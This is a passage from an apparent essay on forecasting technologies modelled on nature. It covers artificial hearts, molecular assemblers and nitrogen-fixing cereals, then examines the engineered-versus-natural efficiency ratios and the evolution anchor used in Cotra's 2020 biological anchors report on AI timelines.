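The programme's most ambitious solution to the power problem was a plutonium-powered heart. In February 1972 John Norman, a surgeon at Harvard, implanted a nuclear-powered pump in a calf to assist its own heart. The Harvard Crimson's *Medical School Team Successfully Implants Nuclear-Powered Heart Device in Living Calf* reported that Lowell Harmison, then head of the artificial heart programme, expected a nuclear-powered heart to be ready to be considered for human testing at the end of the decade. Norman called the project a "moonshot" and said that an electrically powered total heart already used energy more efficiently than the natural one.

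The calf's pump ran for eight hours, until a tube kinked. According to *Atomic hearts* (McKellar, 2016), Norman had implanted devices in 15 calves by 1974. The calves survived for hours rather than days, as devices leaked or broke and heat caused internal injuries. The engine ran at about 480 °C and used 120 grams of plutonium-238. A rival design from the Atomic Energy Commission needed only 60 grams but was never implanted in an animal. Its reviewers complained in 1974 that it had more than a dozen gears, and found it hard to imagine it working for ten years without service.

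Harmison had also said in 1972 that the electric total heart was ready for long-term animal trials. A year later, Dennis wrote in the National Heart and Lung Institute's *Justification of reorganization of DTA* (1973) that one contractor had implanted an electric total heart in 56 animals and that none had recovered enough to come off the respirator. Nobody had documented an analysis of why they failed to recover.

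Government support for nuclear hearts ended by 1977, partly because of tight budgets and public fear of plutonium, so the forecast didn't fail on technical grounds alone. McKellar puts much of the emphasis on the politics. But calves were dying within hours in 1974, so human testing by 1980 would have been very unlikely even with full public support.

### Barney Clark and the partial pump

On 1 December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah began implanting the first artificial heart intended to be permanent in Barney Clark, a retired dentist. The Jarvik-7 ran on compressed air from a 400-pound machine. Clark lived for 112 days, needed three further operations, and more than once asked his doctors to turn the heart off. *The Total Artificial Heart* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to him and the four other people who received a Jarvik-7 as a permanent replacement.

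| Patient | Year of implant | Days survived | Cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barney Clark | 1982 | 112 | Multiple organ failure |
| Bill Schroeder | 1984 | 620 | Died after four strokes |
| Murray Haydon | 1985 | 488 | Infection and kidney failure |
| Leif Stenberg | 1985 | 229 | Stroke |
| Jack Burcham | 1985 | 11 | Bleeding and kidney failure |

The listed causes of death are mostly problems that the 1969 task force had warned about, and none is a failure to pump enough blood. Even the patients who lived for more than a year died from these causes.

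In May 1988 Claude Lenfant, director of the renamed National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, announced that it would stop funding complete artificial hearts that September. Only four months earlier, it had awarded four research groups more than $22 million to work on them. Lenfant said the institute couldn't afford both complete hearts and human trials of implantable partial pumps, which were nearly ready. Reports of complications with the Jarvik-7 had also influenced him. Senators Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy pressured NIH, which restored the money. According to Caplan and Zink, Lenfant thought a fully implantable total heart was still at least ten years away, and this "not before" forecast proved correct.

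The partial pumps turned out much better. A left ventricular assist device, or LVAD, helps the left ventricle pump blood round the body while the patient's heart stays in place. DeBakey's team had first tried one in a person in July 1963. He told Time that surgeons could already support part of the heart temporarily but were far from ready to replace all of it, which was a much better judgement than his three-to-five-year forecast.

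*Advances in Mechanical Circulatory Support* reports that one-year survival with long-term pumps was 52% in a 2001 trial and is about 87% now. *Long-Term Outcomes of Contemporary Durable Left Ventricular Assist Device Support* reports that among 2,850 European patients with the HeartMate 3, a current LVAD, five-year survival was 75% for those under 50 and 49% for those aged 70 or older. Those figures cover survival with the pump in place, so they exclude what happened to patients after a transplant or pump removal.

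LVADs still have a cable through the skin, and they often put more stress on blood than total hearts do. Fuchs and Kadio give shear stresses of 500 to 3,200 dynes per square centimetre for the centrifugal type, well above the range for air-driven total hearts. LVAD patients still do better, probably in large part because the device leaves much of the natural system running. The right side of the heart still pumps, the heart still releases its hormone, and some patients recover enough for surgeons to remove the device. Since patients who need a total heart are often sicker, comparing survival rates exaggerates the LVAD's advantage.

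Engineers also stopped copying the heartbeat. Newer LVADs use a spinning rotor that moves blood continuously and has no valves or flexing membranes to wear out. William Cohn, a Houston surgeon working on a continuous-flow total artificial heart, told Bagley that nobody had built an aeroplane with flapping wings, so perhaps nobody should try to build a beating heart.

### Permanent hearts in 2025 and 2026

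The SynCardia heart, a descendant of the Jarvik-7, is the only total artificial heart that US regulators currently approve for sale, and only as a bridge to a transplant. In its main trial, 79% of recipients survived to get a transplant, compared with 46% of a control group. It works much less well as a long-term replacement. Masarone and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 299 patients in which 42% were alive after a year, and a single hospital's record of 196 patients in which 34% were.

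Its European rival, Aeson, lines its pumping chambers with treated tissue from cattle. Fuchs and Kadio report that the first ten recipients showed no loss of von Willebrand factor over a combined 2,087 days, so engineers may have solved one part of the blood problem. But in December Aeson's maker, CARMAT (2025), announced that a French court had approved its sale out of receivership to a new company, and that CARMAT's shareholders would probably lose everything. Aeson too is approved only as a bridge to transplant, but the new company plans a trial and hopes for European approval for permanent use within two to three years.

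Cohn's device, BiVACOR, has a single rotor, held in place by magnets without contact, so it should have no mechanical wear. The first five US patients received it as a bridge to a transplant, and the first of them had it for eight days. An Australian patient went home and lived with it for more than 100 days before a transplant. Two later Australian patients died of bleeding in the brain several weeks after implantation. An independent review found that the device hadn't caused the deaths and pointed to the management of blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs. Even if the rotor was not at fault, patients need those drugs because they have an artificial heart, so the deaths still count against the treatment as a whole.

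BiVACOR still uses a cable through the skin, although an earlier total artificial heart, the AbioCor, received energy through intact skin. Surgeons first implanted the AbioCor in a patient in July 2001, and it won US approval in 2006. Its maker later withdrew it because of clots, strokes and trouble balancing the two sides of the circulation.

In the mid-1960s DeBakey said an artificial heart was three to five years away, and people are still making forecasts. A cardiologist overseeing the Australian patient said in an article republished by The Texas Heart Institute that "within the next decade" artificial hearts would become the alternative for patients who can't get a donor heart. Masarone and colleagues think a heart that works indefinitely might appear within ten years.

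The table scores the older forecasts, with "early" again meaning too soon.

| Forecast | Date implied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeBakey: permanent heart in three to five years, given $50 million | About 1970 | Early, but the money didn't come at once |
| NIH programme: test in a person | 14 February 1970 | Right only if Cooley's device counts |
| NIH programme: specifications for mass production | 1970 | Early |
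| Kantrowitz: 30 years at the current rate | 1996 | Early |
| Harmison: nuclear heart ready for consideration of human tests | About 1980 | Early, and then abandoned |
| Lenfant: at least ten years away | Not before 1998 | Right |
| Institute of Medicine: trials of long-term total hearts | Early 2000s | Right |
| Institute of Medicine: reliable LVAD | Late 1990s | Roughly right |
| Institute of Medicine: reliable total heart | About 2005 | Early |

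Caplan and Zink estimate that NIH spent about $10 million a year on partial pumps alone for a decade and a half from 1973. That is roughly three times what DeBakey asked for, before adjusting for inflation, though his defenders could say that his condition was never met. More money sooner would surely have helped, but it's hard to believe that it would have produced a permanent heart by 1970.

The last three rows come from a 1991 report by an Institute of Medicine committee. The committee's forecasts were more accurate than those of the 1960s surgeons, especially for partial pumps, where it could draw on decades of trials.

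### Molecular machines

Living cells are also full of machines far smaller than any engineers can build. In a 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that cells store information, make substances and move, all on a tiny scale. He invited his audience to imagine people making equally small things that did what their makers wanted.

In a 1981 paper on molecular engineering, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building molecular machines by designing new proteins. Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, read genetic instructions and join amino acids into chains, which fold into proteins that cut, carry and assemble other molecules. Drexler thought that if chemists could design new proteins, they could make simple molecular tools, use those to make better ones, and eventually position reactive molecules with atomic precision. At the time, nobody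 could reliably predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that designers didn't need to, because they could choose sequences that fold predictably.

His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) went on to forecast "assemblers", general-purpose machines that would build almost any stable structure by placing molecules one at a time. The ribosome is much weaker evidence for these. It proves that a programmable molecular machine can link a small set of ready-made parts into a chain, in water, but not that one could build a block of diamond or a computer. The chemist Richard Smalley later made this objection, arguing that the chemistry of enzymes and ribosomes works in water and can't make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler reasonably answered that assemblers wouldn't have to work like enzymes, but then the ribosome is no longer an example of what he was forecasting.

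In 1995, Wired magazine asked several researchers when the first molecular assembler would be built. Drexler predicted 2015, but nobody has built one.

He was right about proteins. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. This should count as a partial success for the argument from nature. But chemists usually make a designed protein by putting its gene into bacteria or other cells, whose own ribosomes then build it with the cell's raw materials and energy.

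### Cereals that fertilise themselves

Beans and other legumes get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria living in nodules on their roots. Wheat, rice and most maize depend on nitrogen from the soil or from fertiliser. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug described a dream of cereal fields getting their nitrogen from nodule bacteria that scientists had developed in 1990. He gave a date, but because he called it a dream, it is only a soft forecast.

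Two years later, Ray Dixon and John Postgate moved the nitrogen-fixing genes from one bacterium, *Klebsiella*, into another, *E. coli*, which then fixed nitrogen too. This made it easy to imagine doing the same with wheat. But no farmer yet grows a cereal engineered to fix its own nitrogen, so Borlaug's date was too early by at least 36 years.

*E. coli* was a far easier host than wheat. Oxygen disables nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, and *E. coli* can live without oxygen, while leaves produce it. The enzyme also uses a lot of energy. A legume's nodule deals with both problems by keeping free oxygen scarce and feeding the bacteria sugars from the plant. Anyone who transfers only the enzyme's genes has to limit oxygen and supply energy in some other way.

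One cereal is already an existence proof for a version of this. Maize from the Sierra Mixe in Mexico drips a sugary gel from its aboveground roots, and the gel houses and feeds nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Allen Van Deynze and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the plants got between 29% and 82% of their nitrogen from the air.

### What the examples depended on

A heart depends on the body to line it with living cells, feed it, cool it and keep bacteria out. A ribosome needs a cell to supply its parts and energy, and nitrogenase needs protection from oxygen. In each case the forecaster saw the device working in nature and predicted when a copy would arrive, but didn't allow enough time to replace the support its surroundings provided. Birds depend on their surroundings too, but the air that holds them up was already available to the Wrights.

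The heart forecasters knew roughly what the surrounding system had to supply. DeBakey named materials and power supply as the obstacles, and Kantrowitz named heat, but they badly underestimated how long these problems would take to solve. Listing everything an organ gets from the rest of the body gives a forecaster a better idea of what engineers must build, but the forecaster still needs evidence about how quickly they can build each part. In 1964 the best available evidence was animals that survived for hours, and it deserved more weight than the moon programme.

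## How far engineered devices fall short of natural ones

A single number would not have described what was wrong with artificial hearts. But when one resource seems to limit a technology, as computing power may limit AI, a forecaster needs a value for the performance gap, k. If computers double in speed every 18 months, as in the earlier example, raising k from 1 to 300 delays the machine by more than 12 years.

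Chanute could estimate k for flight because people had already flown models and weighed engines. In 2020, AI forecasters could not measure a machine with human abilities because none existed, so they looked at how other engineered devices compared with kidneys, leaves and eyes.

### Christiano's comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was a technical adviser for Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). He listed devices that do roughly the same job as something in an organism, and estimated how many orders of magnitude better or worse each device was than its natural counterpart.

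| Device | Measure | Orders of magnitude, compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy cost of building it | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy cost of building it | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Operations per second per watt | 1–2 worse |
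| V100 computer chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Overall performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 2 worse |

Christiano concluded that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gaps to be larger and less consistent.

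These are quick estimates. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 170 watts on average. Christiano didn't know how much power kidneys use, so he took their share of body weight, about 0.5%, and applied it to the body's 80 watts. That gives about half a watt, so the machine uses about 340 times as much power as the kidneys.

For manufacturing, Christiano converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A solar plant costs about a dollar per watt, so it has to run for 20,000 hours to repay its price in electricity, or 4,000 days with five hours of full sun a day. The fastest-growing aquatic plants double in about half a day, so the solar plant takes 8,000 times as long. But most of the solar plant's price pays for things other than energy, while the comparison counts only energy for the aquatic plant. Christiano thought this method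 might exaggerate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

He wanted a more representative sample, though he admitted it's hard to say what that would mean. He also pointed out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless, so nobody tries to build it. The list is therefore probably missing the worst gaps.

The table doesn't always match his working. His calculations give about three orders of magnitude for energy storage, where the table has two, and about five for chip manufacture, where the table has four. He gives very little support for the locomotion figure. He notes that a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms, while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20. That is a 20-fold difference in lift per kilogram of arm, but it doesn't measure energy.

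Six of the nine rows concern using a device rather than building it. If we take the midpoint of each range, the devices in those six rows average 1.75 orders of magnitude worse than nature, a factor of about 56, which is below Christiano's "typical" range. Individual results range from ten times better than nature to several thousand times worse. At five years per order of magnitude, that spread covers more than 20 years of forecast dates.

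### A chip against a brain

The comparison closest to AI is between a brain and the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Christiano put the chip at 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the brain at 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. By those figures, the chip performs 0.17 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the brain 50 trillion, so the brain is 300 times more efficient.

He thought this overstated the difference by roughly a factor of ten. The V100 calculates with 16-bit numbers, and 8 bits would probably suit the brain's operations better. It also moves more data per operation than a simulated brain might need. And 1,000 trillion was the top of his range for the brain, which started at 100 trillion.

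We can repeat the calculation with a more recent chip, Nvidia's B200, which has a rated peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s at 1,000 watts. Christiano's figure for the V100 was two-fifths of its rated peak, and two-fifths of the B200's peak is 900 trillion. The brain's advantage then falls from a factor of 300 to about 56. The table shows how both results change when the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is set to each end of Carlsmith's range and Christiano's.

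| Assumed FLOP/s of the brain | Brain's advantage over a V100 | Brain's advantage over a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 times | None: the chip is 1.8 times better |
| 10^14 | 30 times | 6 times |
| 10^15 | 300 times | 56 times |
| 10^17 | 30,000 times | 5,600 times |

So uncertainty about the brain matters far more here than the choice of chip. But the ratio also changes as chips improve, so anyone who uses a ratio like this as k has to say which year it describes. The research group Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per watt doubles about every three years in machine-learning chips, and at that rate the factor of 56 would disappear in about 17 years. Christiano's example from 2000 is a Celeron processor that did 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts, so on the same assumptions the brain was two million times more efficient than that chip.

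### An albatross, a butterfly and a Boeing 747

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) examined one technology much more carefully. It compared two animals and nine flying machines on the distance travelled per unit of energy, and on that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. These are six of the eleven flyers.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) |
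|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross, pedal-powered | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

In mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross was roughly two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747, but the monarch butterfly was less efficient than several machines. In distance alone per unit of energy, the butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine, the Spirit of Butts' Farm, which crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The 747 came last on this measure. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won" and calculated that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the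 energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

The two measures differ so much because the second is the first divided by the flyer's mass. AI Impacts' middle estimates imply that the model aeroplane weighs about 6,000 times as much as the butterfly. The butterfly is less than twice as efficient as the aeroplane at moving each gram of itself, so its 11,000-fold lead on the second measure comes almost entirely from its lower mass.

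Both animals use air currents, and AI Impacts didn't count energy from the wind as energy used, which makes a big difference to their scores. In still air, a flyer's score on the first measure is its glide ratio (metres travelled forwards for each metre of height lost) times the efficiency of its muscles or engine, divided by 9.8, the strength of gravity. With a glide ratio of about 20 and muscles that turn about a fifth of their fuel into work, an albatross would score roughly 0.4, at the bottom of the 747's range. Someone forecasting engines would want to leave out the bird's ability to exploit the wind, though it is a real achievement.

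AI Impacts called the study weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve, since it had few examples and neither was optimizing purely for these measures. It also found that all eleven flyers fell within two orders of magnitude of each other on mass times distance, but spanned more than eight on distance alone. It took the narrow range as some evidence of a natural limit. That seems plausible, because birds and aeroplanes both have to push air downwards to stay up. Where the same physics constrains both designs this tightly, k can't be very far from 1. Nobody has found a comparable constraint on how much computation is needed for a task such as writing a proof.

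For flight, the purpose usually determines which measure to use. An airline should care about mass times distance, while someone who wants to send a tiny camera across a continent should care about distance alone. Choosing a measure is harder for AI. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, lists separate measures for energy, space, speed, circuit size and the amount of data needed for learning.

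Even for energy alone, the gap between brains and AI systems depends on whether we compare running them or training them. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems for learning over a lifetime. A brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which one B200 chip would use in seven months. Training a model on 20,000 of those chips for three months would take about 8,000 times as much energy as the brain uses in 30 years. For running the same number of operations, the gap is a factor of 56. The model would also have read far more than any person, so the training figure doesn't compare equal amounts of education.

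### How the ratios entered the 2020 report

Cotra needed to estimate how many FLOP/s a transformative model would use when running. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, but an AI might need more or less. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that human designers might do better than blind evolution, or might do worse because many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Cotra tried to settle this by checking whether humans or evolution usually did better when both had worked on the same problem.

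One estimate was that machine learning is probably about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, which is the middle of Christiano's range for dialysis machines and other engineered devices. Cotra combined this estimate with comparisons between AI systems and animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. For instance, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about equally impressive. She settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude, and so estimated that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s.

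The difference between 1 and 2.5 is larger than it looks because k affects training compute twice. A model that does more computation per second needs more compute to process each piece of training data. In Cotra's main method, it also has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and so needs more data. If the data needed rises in proportion to the parameters, a tenfold increase in k raises training compute a hundredfold. A penalty of 2.5 instead of 1 would then have raised the requirement by three more orders of magnitude. With effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, making up that difference takes more than five years.

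Comparisons with nature also influenced Cotra's estimate based on a human lifetime. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for the billion seconds it takes to grow up performs about 10^24 FLOP, but her median for this method was about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists the usual inefficiency of human inventions as one reason for the higher figure.

### Would the answer have been the same in 2000?

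David Schneider-Joseph objected to the 2.5 figure in a February 2026 comment on Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He argued that most of the comparisons behind it "had little to do with where ML algorithms were in 2020" and would have given a very similar estimate for the state of machine learning 20 years earlier or later.

That isn't literally true of every comparison. The chip ratio changed enormously after 2000, and Christiano thought that solar panels had become about 100 times cheaper since the 1960s. But these changes came from better chips and cheaper panels. If someone had found a way to train a model with a tenth of the computation, no entry in Christiano's table would have changed. The entries measure k for other technologies, and even the chip entry measures operations per watt, whereas Cotra needed to know how many operations the software would require.

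Cotra's own assumptions show how much this matters. She expected the computation needed for a fixed task to halve every 24 to 42 months, depending on the method. That is a 50-fold to 1,000-fold improvement over 20 years. So if 2.5 orders of magnitude was right in 2020, the correct figure for 2000 was about 4 to 5.5. A method that gives the same answer in both years must be off by nearly an order of magnitude or more in at least one of them.

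Schneider-Joseph added that faster progress makes the problem worse. The main study Cotra used for algorithmic progress found a halving time of 16 months for the image-recognition task she relied on, but between 25 days and six months for some other, mostly harder tasks. At six months per halving, the requirement would fall by twelve orders of magnitude in 20 years. That is too far to extrapolate, but even five years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Cotra needed to know both where algorithms stood in 2020 and how fast they were improving. Her estimate of where they stood relied partly on comparing engineered devices with natural organs such as kidneys, and her estimate of the rate of improvement was much too slow.

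Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had also used the comparisons with animals, which he hoped would partly escape the objection. They do partly escape it, because they involve real AI systems of the time. A StarCraft program from 2000 with a honeybee's worth of computation would have been much less impressive than DeepMind's, so this method would have given a different answer in 2000. But there is no standard measure of how impressive a system is, and Alexander had asked in his 2022 review whether the honeybee comparison was about winning online games or stinging people.

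He found the objection interesting enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, where he asked people who knew the report better whether they had all missed it. At least one critic had come close to raising it. *A review of the bio anchors report*, written in April 2022, argued that the brain might have some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack. The amount was a free parameter, and anyone who thought it was large could ignore most of Cotra's calculation. The review called for more work on estimating that amount, which can't be done by comparisons with solar panels.

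### What the ratios are good for

The ratios give a forecaster a reason not to assume k is 1. They also show that engineers can build something useful without matching nature. Dialysis machines use hundreds of times as much energy as kidneys, but they still keep people alive, because hospitals can easily buy the electricity. A forecaster who said artificial kidneys would be impossible until they were as efficient as real ones would have made the Subscriber's mistake about birds.

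The same may be true of AI. A commenter on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* noted that a computer using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour to run than his local minimum wage. At Christiano's price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, its 200 kilowatts would cost $10 an hour. That excludes the chips, which Christiano thought cost far more than the power to run them. So the energy gap affects what a brain-like AI would cost to run, but it probably wouldn't determine when someone could build one.

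Energy ratios may also be a biased guide to computation. In the discussion of *a review of the bio anchors report*, one reader expected evolution to have optimized much more than AI developers for saving energy, but not for saving computation. An animal that wastes food may starve, while a company can pay for a bigger power supply. If that's right, the advantage of brains over machines should be larger in energy than in the number of operations, and Christiano's typical range is too pessimistic when used as k for algorithms.

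To get a better estimate, researchers could compare an AI system and a brain on the same task, count the operations each one uses, and repeat the measurement every few years. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed a similar study of other technologies. It listed 32 problems, from jumping to storing energy, and set out to measure how long engineers take to get from half of nature's performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. Those times would show how quickly k usually falls, which a comparison at a single date can't. The project has not yet produced results.

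## Evolution's search time as a measure of difficulty

A performance gap compares a finished machine with a finished organ, so it doesn't show how long engineers will take to find a working design (the design lag). Some people have tried to estimate this lag from how long evolution took to produce the natural version, or from how much computation animals' brains did along the way. They treat evolution as a search, although nothing in nature is looking for a design, because each generation contains many slightly different organisms and the ones that reproduce most pass on more of their traits.

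### A million years for a flying machine

On 7 October 1903, Samuel Langley's full-sized flying machine fell into the Potomac about a hundred yards from its launching track. Two days later the New York Times published an editorial on the crash, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take 1,000 years to evolve into a good flier, and a bird with no wings 10,000. On that basis, mathematicians and mechanics working together continuously might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years.

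Both figures for engineers are 1,000 times the figures for birds, and the writer never explained that factor. The editorial does give three reasons to expect engineers to be slower. A bird keeps trying to fly, which supposedly helps its body develop wings, while a machine is passive matter. Engineers also have worse materials, and small construction errors that would be harmless in most machines would ruin a flying one. The first reason is bad biology, because a bird's efforts don't change the wings that its chicks inherit. The other two are real difficulties, but neither implies a factor of 1,000. The tone is mocking throughout, so the writer may not have taken the numbers very seriously.

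The Wrights flew 69 days later, a coincidence people still bring up, as in Funnell (2025), *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*. Even the lower forecast was too long by a factor of about five million. But the writer was right about Langley's machine, which barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*. Engineers had also been working on flight long before October 1903. They took about a century if we count from 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft.

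The writer's figures for birds were also far too low. Birds evolved from ground-living dinosaurs over tens of millions of years. Correcting the figures but keeping the factor of 1,000 would have made the forecast worse, putting the flying machine tens of billions of years away. The forecast depended on the ratio of engineering time to evolutionary time. The writer guessed that this ratio was 1,000, but engineering took a century and evolution took tens of millions of years, so it was less than one in 100,000.

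### The evolution anchor

The modern version measures evolution in computation instead of years. That is a real improvement, because a fast enough computer could get through hundreds of millions of years' worth of brain activity in much less time. In her 2020 report, Cotra used the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons as one of her biological anchors. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

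| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first nervous systems | 10^16 seconds | About 600 million years |
| Animals alive at any one time | 10^21 | Estimates of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes (tiny worms) today |
| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | A well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses |
| Total | 10^41 FLOP | |

Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds than 10^16, but a factor of two hardly matters here. Cotra treated the average animal as a nematode because small animals dominate the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25, and people didn't exist for nearly all of the period.

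*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives evolution's total computation as 10^45 FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41. The same blogger's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten (2022), gives the right total, though it uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s. The error of four orders of magnitude moves the forecast date by only about seven years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, and by four years at the actual rate of 10.7-fold.

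Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012 by counting neurons. They estimated that about 10^25 neurons exist at any one time, a tenth of them in insects, and considered models of a neuron ranging from very crude to very detailed. By their estimate, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. (The low end looks like an error, since their crudest model of a neuron, at about 1 FLOP/s, gives 10^34 FLOP/s.) They concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't be enough for a straightforward simulation. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies would greatly reduce the computation needed, but they couldn't say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

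### Why Cotra considered it generous

Cotra doubted that developers would need anything like 10^41 FLOP. The size of a natural population depends on how much its habitat can support, not on what would save computation. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can easily die of an infection. Developers can instead test directly for the abilities they want.

She also compared evolution with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The world's animals performed 10^25 FLOP every second, so they did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

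She could have lowered the estimate for these reasons, but she left it unchanged, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons. Astral Codex Ten likewise treated the figure as relevant only as "an extreme upper bound", because it includes evolution that presumably wasn't necessary for human intelligence, such as that of Australia's marsupials.

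Even so, Cotra didn't treat the anchor as a strict ceiling. She put the chance that a transformative model would need more than this at about 10%. She thought 25% was defensible but didn't see how 50% could be. She assumed in her model that if the requirement was higher than the anchor, transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

### What a latest date would require

Cotra's 10% was conditional on developers having the data and training environments they needed. She expected an environment to take much less computation to run than the model being trained in it. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so rerunning evolution requires simulating those too. Training AlphaGo, for instance, required keeping track of the Go board as well as running the model. He didn't know how large the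 error was. Running the video game Minecraft takes roughly 500 billion FLOP/s, but simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer.

The size of the error depends on how many animals can share a simulated world. Running one copy of Minecraft for 10^16 seconds adds 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But if every nematode had its own copy, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48. The worlds would need as much computation as the animals if 50 million nematodes shared each copy. A square metre of soil can hold more than a million nematodes, so 50 million might occupy a small garden. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is therefore too low if evolution needs each small garden to be simulated in much more detail than Minecraft provides.

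*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that the bound may be far too low. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) list figures as high as 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom thought such extreme pessimism was probably unfounded. Developers could build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning without looking much like nature.

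They're probably right, but assuming a simplified world makes the anchor less persuasive. Evolution really did produce intelligence with about that much brain activity, and nobody has seen the same thing happen in a simplified world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world that could produce intelligence. They gave up partly because any answer would depend on speculation about what might be enough rather than on what evolution actually took. They also summarise a point from Jennifer Lin, another critic of the report, who noted that developers would need a range of possible brain designs like the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect those brains to the world.

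Ahuja and Schmidt then tried a different method, converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. They got 6 × 10^40 using the brain's rate of conversion and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's, both close to Cotra's figure. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because the result depends mostly on what fraction of the sunlight they chose to count. The sunlight reaching the Earth in 10^16 seconds carries about 1.7 × 10^33 joules, which would yield nearly 10^47 FLOP at the efficiency of a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, so they must have counted less than a millionth of it.

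A latest date also depends on computing power growing for long enough. At the rated peak of Nvidia's B200 chip, 10^41 FLOP would use about 70 million times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. If chips keep doubling their FLOP per joule every three years, the energy needed will take almost 80 years to fall to one year's supply. To get there sooner, much of the reduction would have to come from better algorithms. But an algorithm that learns faster doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a world for a given length of time.

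The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If it does, even an absurd procedure like simulating the evolution of animals eventually becomes affordable. Scott Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this was only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. The complaint is fairer for the evolution anchor than for anchors that require less compute, because the trend has to last longer. In his 2022 review, Alexander cut the share of GDP that a developer would spend on training from 1% to 0.1% and assumed that computing prices would fall more slowly, among other changes. With those inputs, the evolution anchor implied that human-level AI would probably not arrive this century.

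### Earth may have been lucky

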